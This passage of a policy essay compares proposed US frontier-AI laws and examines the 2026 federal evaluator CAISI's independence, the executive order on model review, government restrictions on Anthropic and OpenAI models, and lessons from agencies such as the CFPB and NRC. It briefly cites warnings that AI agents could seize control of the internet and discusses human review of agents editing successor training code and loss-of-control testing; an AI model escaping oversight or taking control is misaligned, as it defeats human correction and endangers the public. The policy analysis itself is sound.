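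The oversight requirement may be the most practical of the three. CAISI could require a named person to approve each large training run, or require researchers to review a fixed share of the changes that AI agents make to a successor model's training code. Some of this oversight would become a formality if one employee had to supervise thousands of agents, but an on-site evaluator could check whether reviewers ever rejected anything.

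Company leaders have asked for steps in this direction. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that a group of AI agents might take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Other leaders agreed with Amodei, but this did not commit them to a particular law.

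On November 30, Amodei outlined five rules for legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out:

- Companies would assess risks from training and internal use as well as from release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
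- The government could stop training or deployment if capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

These rules are much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's conduct gives some support to Schiff's point about collective action. It has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is a real commercial sacrifice. But it plans to try a wait of only 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, while asking Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. A short trial may just be a sensible way to learn what a company loses by waiting. It is also what a company might do if it thought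 a longer wait was safer but would lose too much ground by waiting alone. A company that slows down because a statute requires it is also much less exposed to an antitrust suit than one that does so by agreement with other companies.

### Why most of SAFE would start after 18 months

The Secretary of Commerce would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. CAISI would need that time to draft standards and to take and answer public comments, while also recruiting evaluators and obtaining security clearances for them. Companies can't comply until the standards are written, and a court might strike down standards written in a hurry.

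Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of it would apply from September 2028. They say some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. Even if it came a year later, the limits on pace would take effect only after it had happened.

Emergency orders address only some of the dangers. Jacobs describes them as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, which suits a model about to help someone build a weapon. But if research speeds up a little every week, the danger may never be clearly immediate.

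Congress could put measures that need no technical standard into effect sooner and let the safety standards follow. Evaluators could enter companies as soon as CAISI hired them. Developers could start notifying the government before they used a more capable model internally. A waiting period like Amodei's requires little more than a definition of the models it covers and a set length.

### One release under both bills

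Suppose both bills are fully in force and a company is developing the model described earlier, whose filters fail when a user rephrases a question about growing a dangerous virus. The company finishes training in January, wants its researchers to use the model immediately, and plans to sell it in March.

| Stage | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| January: researchers want to use the model | The approval requirement applies only to release | Government evaluators test the model first |
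| March: the company wants to sell it | A verification organization assesses it and the regulator decides | Government evaluators test it against federal standards |
| The testers find the weakness | The regulator can withhold approval until the company fixes it | The company must fix it if the model falls short of the standards; the Secretary can also block the release |
| The testers find nothing, and officials take no decision | The company waits | The company can probably sell the model if it meets the standards |

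If the testers found the weakness, the public would be equally safe under either bill. Under the SAFE AI Act, they would probably find it two months earlier, before the model had helped to build its successor. But the Act depends on one group of government testers, whereas several verification organizations might try different attacks.

The last row matters because the bills differ in what happens when officials are slow to act. The MONITOR Act requires a positive decision, so an overworked regulator would delay releases. Under the SAFE AI Act, a failure to act would tend to favour the company, provided that the evaluators had finished their tests. Neither bill helps if the testers never think of rephrasing the question. The model would then go on sale with the weakness, and the government would have to use its power to stop it afterwards.

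### Broader and stricter proposals

Interest in blocking models extends beyond these sponsors. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The News International names the majority leader, John Thune, and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz as its drafters. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) thought the draft was a long way from a deal, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

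Senator Maria Cantwell's framework is important mainly because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST and would normally handle a bill giving CAISI new powers. When the majority changes in January, she would ordinarily become chair and decide which bills get a hearing. Her support may therefore matter more to Schiff's bill than any particular clause.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing companies as well as models. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework that is not yet a bill, would require developers valued at $1 billion or more to have a charter from Congress to operate, and the government would have to clear high-risk systems before release. Charters would need renewal every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

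A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had working rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that violated the law could be broken up, and executives could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January.

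The definition of superintelligence is the main difficulty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. AP describes current frontier models as expertly solving complex, multistep problems on their own, so a prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale are illegal. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to Casar's stated aim of banning AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban on only those systems would be easier to defend, though regulators would still need a way to test for that ability.

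Supporters of a ban can reply that vagueness is tolerable if the alternative is extinction, but supporters of the SAFE AI Act can answer that CAISI could impose a very slow pace without making it permanent.

### Delay and political abuse

When there are too few testers, some models go untested under OpenAI's deadline rule, whereas under an approval rule they wait in a queue. If developers submit fifteen models a year and the regulator can assess ten, ten models are waiting after two years, and a new submission waits a year. Companies would strongly dislike these delays, which could help CAISI by giving them a reason to ask Congress to increase its budget.

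The FDA's experience suggests that more funding can shorten reviews, but with some risk to safety. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for meeting target dates, and reviews became much faster. But in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before those dates were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, hurried officials review products less carefully even when the law doesn't automatically approve a product after a missed deadline.

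A delay would also slow access for the defenders Lehane wants to equip quickly, but the regulator could approve a limited release to hospitals, utilities and security firms while it finished the review.

Opponents also fear political abuse of the approval power, and drug regulation offers an example. In 2011 the FDA's scientists concluded that pharmacies could sell an emergency contraceptive without an age limit, but the Secretary of Health overruled them. Sixteen months later, in 2013, a federal judge found the decision politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. A Commerce Secretary with power over AI releases could similarly overrule staff to block a release by a company that had offended the president, and a 16-month delay would be very long in this industry.

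An official can also refuse approval by doing nothing, which leaves no written reasons to challenge. Courts can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but they rarely do so quickly. A statute could require a written decision by a fixed date and allow a quick appeal, while still keeping the model off the market in the meantime. Supporters can also reply that officials already stop models without such a statute, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

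### Incumbents and China

Drug law eases the burden of approval on small companies by waiving the application fee, now over $4 million, for their first product. Congress could do the same for AI.

Limits on how fast capabilities can grow could also protect incumbents. If the limit is the same percentage each year for every company, a company that starts at half the leader's level will remain at half when both grow as fast as allowed. CAISI could avoid this by limiting only companies at the frontier and letting the others catch up.

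President Trump objects that strict rules would let China catch up, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of "negative forces", according to AFP. The effect depends on the size of the U.S. lead and how often releases are delayed. If the United States were six months ahead, a 90-day wait for each generation of models would erase the lead in two generations, assuming China kept its pace.

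Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, delaying an American release also delays the Chinese copy. This answer is reasonable for a wait of a few months but weaker for the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, which would need either an international agreement or a lead that export controls could preserve indefinitely.

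### What a test can establish

Approval can only be as good as the tests behind it. Suppose two in every hundred models are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. For every hundred models tested, the regulator would stop about eleven, of which fewer than two would be dangerous. The share of dangerous models among those approved would be about 0.5%, down from 2% without the test. Many people would accept several mistaken delays for each dangerous model stopped if the danger were mass death.

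If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, about 1.8% of approved models would be dangerous. Companies would face nearly the same delays, the public would be hardly any safer, and customers might trust a model more because the government had approved it.

Present tests for loss of control may well be closer to the second case. Supporters reply that if nobody can show a model to be safe, the company should wait. Opponents answer that this turns an approval process into a ban Congress never voted for. Both sides are right that the model would be held back, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of the uncertainty.

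In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, King prefers licensed private assessment to detailed technical standards written into law, because capabilities and best practices change. This objection is weaker against the SAFE AI Act if CAISI can revise the standards as the science improves.

Tests are also better for some dangers than for others. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model finds exploitable flaws in software, or whether its filters stop questions about pathogens. Congress could start by requiring approval based on those tests. For loss of control, it could rely for now on evaluators inside the companies, human review of automated research and a waiting period, none of which requires an official to certify that a model is safe.

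## Whether the federal evaluator can be independent of the White House

Every plan that relies on CAISI's findings assumes that officials will not suppress inconvenient findings or fire the people who produce them. No statute protects CAISI, and its record in 2026 shows how much the White House could change as a result.

### Two directors and a deleted announcement

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national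 cyber director.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. On May 5, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Fall called independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI. White House officials then told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order. CAISI kept testing models, so the deletion mainly affected what the public could read.

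### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order almost failed in late May, when the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had phoned the president with objections. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the draft was about as modest as a federal intervention could be. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would have to improvise in an emergency, under great political pressure.

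Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. The government would get up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft, and the lead agencies must also consult the Secretary of Commerce, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary review.

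1. Agencies build a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
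4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design this framework. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but CAISI does not appear in the text.

The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a virus would fall outside it. The 30-day limit also protects developers less than it appears to, because it ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that.

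Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting. This clause restricts only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that thought officials were running a licensing system could not sue them for violating section 3(c).

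The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find the danger.

### The halt to publication

About a week after the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the administration resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

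Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter of June 26 that welcomed the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a warning that a classified report could not have given them.

In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute still published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites this assessment in an August letter to Lutnick, but complains that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration itself had told CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to study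 that subject and publish where appropriate.

Selective publication could mislead readers more than publishing nothing would. If officials released unfavourable results about Chinese models but kept those about American models secret, readers would get a distorted comparison even if every published sentence were true. One assessment doesn't establish that officials had such a policy, but nobody outside the government can check whether they did.

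### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Five Democratic senators recount these events in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak.

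The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). Congress exempted decisions under that law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Officials therefore did not have to take comments or publish a reasoned explanation, and Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue. After private negotiations, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. It reserved the right to "reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

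In late June, Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

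OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*), which implies that officials could refuse a customer. In public, OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only told officials who the partners were.

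On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The preview had begun twelve days earlier, so the wait was roughly the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for. Agencies had until August 1 to write the review framework, so officials restricted and then cleared the model before the rules for reviewing it were due.

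CAISI seems to have had little influence on either case, although Transformer reports that it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access, and when it is released to the public. Participation is formally voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

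Defenders of the administration can point out that OpenAI broke no law by launching a model, whereas a drug company would by selling an unapproved drug. Axios's source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic suspension, so fear of an export control cannot be the only reason it cooperated. The source attributed the request to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities.

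The legal distinction matters less than it seems, because officials could make refusal risky without a licensing law. They could have responded with an export control, which they had just shown they could impose within a day. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI changed its launch plan at the government's request and waited for clearance before releasing the model widely.

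In a later, milder case, OpenAI submitted its model Astra for review before release in September. Altman noted that the process was not compulsory and added, "But we of course did it". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that he called the review productive, which hardly suggests a serious dispute. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated critical for cyber capability, so a responsible developer might have wanted a government review anyway. The case is good evidence that OpenAI now treats review as routine, but it does little to show that officials would have stopped the company from releasing Astra without one.

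Three cases involving two companies are too few to show how officials treat the whole industry, but they raise a question about equal treatment. Anthropic had almost no notice before all users lost access to two of its models, while OpenAI negotiated a limited launch for a model of reportedly similar ability. The difference may be due to Anthropic's models already being on the market when OpenAI's was not. The administration's long legal and political fight with Anthropic over military contracts may also explain it. A published standard would let outsiders check whether officials had applied the same test to both companies.

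The Center for American Progress worries about worse cases, in which officials could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and reject the other, or delay a company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models. It wants that power to come with disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

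### Congress's questions and a secret framework

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, by the order's deadline, but did not publish it. It also did not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

Two days later the five senators asked the administration what standards it applies, what legal authority it has, which officials are responsible and how companies can appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish a single jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Much of their argument was commercial. They said that if Washington can cut off an American model without warning, a hospital or an allied government may choose a Chinese one that it can download and keep.

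Khanna's letter followed on August 13. CAISI had lost its second director of the year in July, when Fall resigned after about three months. Khanna cites reports that the White House had pushed Fall out. The Commerce Department confirmed the departure without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI as well.

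Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued four federal bodies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the testing framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the review, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the group asked the court to stop agencies from withholding records that are not classified. The government could therefore comply and still keep a properly classified test secret. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents.

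### Staff move closer to the White House

In October, CNA reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers.

On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is probably the same arrangement or a closely related one. CAISI still had no permanent director, and its yearly allocation was still $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

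Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a test result. The evidence concerns conditions that would make such interference easy to carry out and hard to detect. CAISI's staff had seen one director dismissed within days, and they now reported informally to the offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. An employee who expected a finding to annoy those offices might soften it without being asked.

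### The case for closeness to the president

An elected president has a better democratic claim than a NIST scientist to decide how much risk the country should accept, because voters can punish a president who chooses badly. If testers concluded that a model helped hackers a little and defenders a lot, the decision whether to release it would depend on values as well as measurements.

This argument supports presidential control over the decision but not over the test result. A 2019 dispute at the weather service, which like CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, illustrates the difference. That September, Trump wrongly warned that Hurricane Dorian would hit Alabama, and forecasters in Birmingham publicly stated that it would not. Their parent agency then issued an unsigned statement disavowing them. An inquiry later found that the agency's acting head had violated its policy on scientific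 integrity. Because the forecasts were public, everyone could compare them with the president's claim and then with the weather. Voters could not check a president's claim about an AI model against an evaluation that was never published.

CAISI has good reason to keep test questions and unfixed weaknesses secret. If it published a working method for getting past a model's safeguards before the developer fixed it, attackers would use it. Developers could also train their models to do well on a published test. These reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. The senators suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which would protect most of what needs protection.

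Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, makes a related criticism in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, another printing of the AP story. Toh thinks treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The order's purely cyber threshold gives this criticism some support.

The practical case for placing the evaluator close to the White House is stronger. CAISI was further from the White House in June, and officials largely ignored it. A unit that reports to the president's advisers might at least get them to hear its findings. AP also quotes the hope that being closer would bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

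Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to the head of government and still test competently. The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. The institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and, like CAISI, no direct regulatory powers. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. But money, staff and access could explain that record better than the officer's advisory role does, and the British government hasn't been removing the institute's directors after a few days in the job.

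Closeness to the White House has so far brought CAISI little visible benefit. White House officials had been invited to help manage it since April, but by November its appropriation had not increased and it had no permanent head. The appropriation may still grow, but only Congress can increase it.

### What a statute would have changed

CAISI had almost no legal protection, and the evidence covers one unit under one president in a single year, so it does not show that a body created by Congress would be treated the same way. The evidence does help identify which protections would have mattered. The table compares the main events with the House Science Committee's version of the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law.

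| What happened in 2026 | Would the committee's bill have prevented it? | What might have |
|---|---|---|
| The White House forced out a director after four days | Probably not, since the Secretary would still choose the director | Legal protection against dismissal |
| Officials told CAISI to stop publishing | No, because CAISI would have no duty to publish | A duty to publish findings by a fixed date, with a classified annex |
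| CAISI staff began reporting informally to the White House | Probably not | A ban on outsiders changing findings, and a record of their contacts with testers |
| The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models | No, because export controls come from another law | Written reasons and a quick appeal, whichever law officials used |
| Officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch | No, because the request needed no legal power | A duty to report such requests to Congress |

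The bill would mainly stop a president from abolishing CAISI by order, which Trump has not tried to do. The Anthropic case is also a reason not to rely on statutes in general, because the most drastic intervention of the year rested on an act of Congress that did not require officials to publish their reasons or give Anthropic an ordinary appeal.

Informal requests would be the hardest to control. Officials may have good reason to call a company about a dangerous model, and the company may have good reason to do what they ask. Banning such calls could prevent a useful warning, but a law could require officials to record each request and send Congress the reasons within a few days. Officials could then still act quickly, but it would be harder for them to favour one company in secret.

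## What makes a public agency last

CAISI had no founding statute in 2026, and most reformers want Congress to write one. But a statute may not be enough to protect an agency. In 2025 the Trump administration came close to emptying the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and debt collectors, even though the bureau had a statute, its own source of money and more than 1,600 employees. Whether an agency lasts also depends on secure funding, leaders whom a president cannot easily remove, skilled staff, and outside groups that would lose something if it disappeared.

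### How often American agencies end

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had closed. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (David Lewis, 2002) explained that this figure was too low because Kaufman had studied only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, and so missed any that opened and closed in between.

Lewis used the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it or changed its name, location and functions together. Its work usually moved to another agency. A change of name alone did not count, so CAISI would be classed as still existing.

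An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office at its creation. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. It more than tripled when one party had held both at the agency's creation and the other party now held both. An AI agency created in 2027, under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, would probably face its greatest danger when either party next held both.

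Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, then estimated which designs last.

| Feature | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| Created by statute instead of executive action | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exempt from ordinary White House budget review | About 60%, against 20% without the exemption |
| Party balance required among its leaders | More than twice as high |
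| Leaders with fixed terms | About 35%, against 25% |
| Regulates others | About 48%, against 25% |

In the model, each feature of an agency multiplies its lifespan by a fixed factor. The estimates imply a median life of about 10 years for an ordinary office created by executive action. Creating the office by statute instead raises the median to about 16 years (a factor of 1.6), and also giving it a regulatory role raises it to about 40 (a further factor of 2.6). Replacing a single head with a commission halves the median, but party balance and fixed terms together multiply it by almost five.

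These are associations, and Congress may give the best protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters. Lewis controlled for an agency's function and for political conditions at its creation, but had no direct measure of its supporters. The data also record closures but not decline, so an agency that had lost its purpose and most of its staff would count the same as a healthy one.

Lewis's explanation is that a new president cannot pull a protected agency far in either direction, so the agency stays close to what the middle of Congress wants and Congress has little reason to close it. If that is right, independence from the president protects an agency much less when Congress itself turns against it.

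### Why some reforms stick

An organisation can survive while the policy it was meant to carry out is undone. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to policies after they become law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, passed with support from both parties, closed dozens of loopholes and cut tax rates for millions of people. Over the next twenty years, the book recounts, politicians of both parties created new tax breaks. The people who had gained from a simpler tax code were too scattered to defend it, and members of Congress still had strong reasons to do favours for organised groups.

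The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted because it changed the industry. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes and later closed the agency that had set them. Some old airlines failed, new ones built their businesses on the freedom to compete, and soon hardly anyone powerful wanted the old system back. Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts if it breaks up the alliance behind the old policy and gives new groups a reason to invest in the new one.

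The timing of costs and benefits also affects whether a reform lasts. The IBM Center for The Business of Government cites Patashnik's example of a 1988 Medicare reform that charged elderly people premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later. They protested, and Congress repealed it. Reforms of federal purchasing in the 1990s did somewhat better. Kelman, who had led them, reports Patashnik's mixed verdict in *How to sustain reforms* (2008): career staff and new technology suppliers supported the changes, but the old interest groups remained.

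Like the Medicare reform, AI oversight would impose costs before people saw the benefits. A few well-organised companies would pay immediately, while the main benefit would be disasters that never happen. An evaluator therefore needs users who would miss it, such as hospitals that check its reports before buying a model or insurers that rely on them to set prices. Businesses were beginning to benefit from CAISI's public warnings about DeepSeek in this way. When White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing, they also cut it off from the people most likely to defend it.

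### Four precedents

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. OTA was also among the few agencies in Lewis's data that were exempt from ordinary White House budget review. In 1995, however, a new Republican majority ended OTA's funding of about $22 million a year to show that it would cut Congress's own spending. Many people read OTA's reports, but nobody needed one to do business. Its design protected it from presidents, but Congress was its only official client and could close it by ending its funding. Congress never repealed the statute, so OTA still exists in law, without staff or money.

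The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order anyone to make them. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because the department might share the blame for a crash. The board has five members, no more than three from one party, and the law lets it send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. Its narrow job has probably protected it as much as any of these rules. After a crash the public wants an explanation, airlines and manufacturers take part in the investigation, and the board's findings impose no direct cost on them.

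That protection did not extend to individual members. President Trump removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, although the statute allows removal only for cause. The NTSB also depends on other agencies to act on its advice. It can work purely as an investigator because the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. CAISI would have no such partner under OpenAI's blueprint, unless the unnamed enforcer of its safety duties turned out to be strong.

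Unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can regulate the industry it oversees. Congress established it in 1974 by splitting an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. Fees from the industry cover most of its budget of nearly $1 billion, though Congress still has to appropriate the money. No company may run a reactor without an NRC licence, so even owners who complain about delays need the commission to stay open.

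This has protected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's existence better than its independent judgment. A president who wants more reactors has no reason to abolish the office that licenses them, but has a strong reason to pressure it to approve them. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and in June he fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

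The MONITOR Act does better on durability than OpenAI's deadline rule, because companies waiting for approval would want the regulator to be well funded. Under OpenAI's rule, a president could leave CAISI short of staff without inconveniencing any developer, and the companies best placed to object might be content with the understaffing.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act and tried to protect it from yearly budget fights. The bureau's director decides how much money it reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer asked whether Dodd-Frank would create lasting support for itself, since the political battle over it had continued after it became law.

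In April 2025 the administration sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of the bureau's employees, which would have left about 200, according to WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*. Lawsuits have so far prevented most of these cuts. That July Congress lowered the funding cap by almost half, from 12% to 6.5%, as NIADA, a trade association of car dealers, notes. (The percentage applies to the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.)

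The administration then found a way to attack the funding without Congress. The statute funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and in November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interpreted "earnings" as profits. The Federal Reserve was losing money at the time, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer, and the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, stopped requesting money. Three federal district courts have since rejected the interpretation, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. In September 2026 the latest, in Oregon, also held that the director has a duty to request what the bureau needs. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes this as the first of the three rulings to find a breach of the Constitution. The question isn't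 settled, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) argues that the first ruling was wrong because funding the bureau from revenue instead of profits raises its own constitutional problem.

Groups that depended on the bureau defended it. Oregon's attorney general and 21 others brought the Oregon case because their offices rely on the bureau's complaint data, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). The bureau's employee union fought the layoffs. In June 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the bureau immediately cut its staff from 1,174 to 556, but sent the new plan back to a lower court for review, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026).

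The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has stopped examining financial companies other than banks, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. Lewis's method would still count the CFPB as a surviving agency. Its statute and defenders have kept it open but have not made its leaders carry out its work.

### Removing the head of an agency

For ninety years Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about a Federal Trade Commission commissioner whom President Roosevelt had fired. The Supreme Court held that Congress could limit the grounds on which a president could remove commissioners because their work was largely "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress later gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies. The Court began to narrow the rule in 2010, and in 2020 it allowed presidents to fire the director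 of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will.

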